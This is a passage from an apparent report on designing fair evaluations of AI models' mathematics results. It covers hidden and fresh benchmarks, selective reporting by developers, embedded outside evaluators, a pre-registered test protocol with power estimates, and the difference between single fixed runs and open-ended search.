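First Proof uses each set of problems once and then publishes it. Evaluators can reuse a secret test set to compare models over time. FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred difficult problems held by Epoch AI, works this way. Abouzaid and colleagues note that its secrecy is incomplete, because OpenAI funded it and has access to some of the problems and solutions.

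Keeping questions hidden prevents a team from trying out prompts on them, but a team that is allowed to submit many times can still publish only its best score. On a test of 300 questions, the best of ten equally good submissions would be up to about 4 points too high, and the best of two less than 2 points too high. Limiting submissions therefore helps, and publishing the score of every submission would help more.

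Many hidden tests have answers that a computer can check, such as a number or formula, so they can be larger. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes one set of 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. The set has ten times as many questions as a First Proof batch, so its standard errors are about a third as large. However, a correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* itself tests models on conjectures sampled at random from recent papers, so no one can pick problems that suit a particular model.

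Evaluators can also use questions that did not exist when developers trained the model. Such questions come from school competitions held after a model's release and from RealMath, a benchmark that collects questions from papers posted after the models' training data ends. Both sources guard against leaked answers, but preventing selective reporting would also require an outsider to run the model as soon as the questions appear and publish that score.

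None of these designs covers companies' internal runs, but evaluators working inside the companies might. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

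An evaluator with access to a company's logs could count the problems its model tried before the company announced a proof, or the benchmark results the company left out of an announcement. But companies' agreements with outside evaluators exist mainly to assess safety, and the access they grant may not cover the relevant logs.

### A minimal protocol for one claim

Suppose a company claims that its model scores higher on competition mathematics when told to check its own work. An outside group could test this claim by fixing eight things before the first run. For each one, the last column of the table gives the kind of attempt that could otherwise go unreported.

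| Item | What the outside group fixes | Kind of attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 400 unpublished problems, drawn at random from a larger pool | Problems |
| Model version | One exact version, named in advance | Models |
| Prompt | The full text with and without the instruction to check, plus temperature, tools and the rule for reading answers | Configurations |
| Budget | 50,000 tokens for each answer, with unfinished answers marked wrong | Configurations |
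| Number of runs | Four answers to each problem with each prompt, or 3,200 in all | Runs |
| Primary score | The difference in pass@1 across all 400 problems, with its confidence interval | Problems |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 3,200 answers, and retry only after a server error, at most three times | Runs |
| Publication | A public notice before the test, then every log on a set date, whatever the result | Whole studies |

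The number of problems and runs determines how small a gain the test can detect. Suppose difficulty varies evenly from problems the model never solves to problems it always solves, and the instruction helps about equally on all of them. The measured gain would then have a standard error of about 1.4 points, giving the test an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points. To have the same chance of detecting a 2-point gain, the group would need about four times as many problems.

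The public notice is necessary because an outside group can also leave results unpublished. Publishing the logs lets readers check most of the other items. For example, readers would notice if 200 of 3,200 planned answers were missing.

The company's earlier experiments would stay private, but they could not bias the result because the company would not have seen the test problems. If it had tried 20 versions of the instruction and submitted the best one, the test would give a fair estimate of how well that version works, but not of how well such instructions work in general. The company would therefore have to state the exact wording in its claim.

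A claim about a mathematical proof also needs a record of the exact statement to prove, any human interventions and the history of the review, as *From Solvers to Research* recommends. In First Proof's first batch, a record of interventions would have resolved much of the doubt about OpenAI's entry.

### A fixed attempt and an open-ended search

A single fixed attempt can make a model look weaker than it is. The prompt may suit it badly, a server may fail, or a difficult proof may need more time than the rules allow. When Jiang and colleagues ran their harness on the third batch, it recorded solutions to eight of the ten problems within a time limit, and to a ninth after they lifted the limit. The extra time seems to have helped, but a language model judged those solutions, so the totals are not comparable with First Proof's refereed scores.

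One attempt per problem is nevertheless a fair measure of pass@1, and understates only what the model could do with more attempts. Researchers can measure both if they report them separately, as Adamczewski and Bloom did for FrontierMath Erdős. First Proof also ran an open experiment in the summer, in which anyone could try a few extra problems with any system. The organisers asked for full transcripts and a record of the resources used, but did not formally verify the solutions. Those problems were not in the benchmark, so the experiment could not show how much further an open-ended search would get than a single run.

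The fixed run should come before the search, because a team that has already searched for weeks knows which approach works and can choose the run's settings accordingly. The search needs its own record of total spending and of every problem it covered, including the failures.

Jiang and colleagues' results on the second batch show why both records matter. Their harness solved eight problems in a first pass that used 584 million tokens. They continued with the other two, which took another 338 million tokens, more than a third of the total. The harness solved one of these and part of the other. They report passes on all ten problems under their own criterion, which counts the partial answer as a pass.
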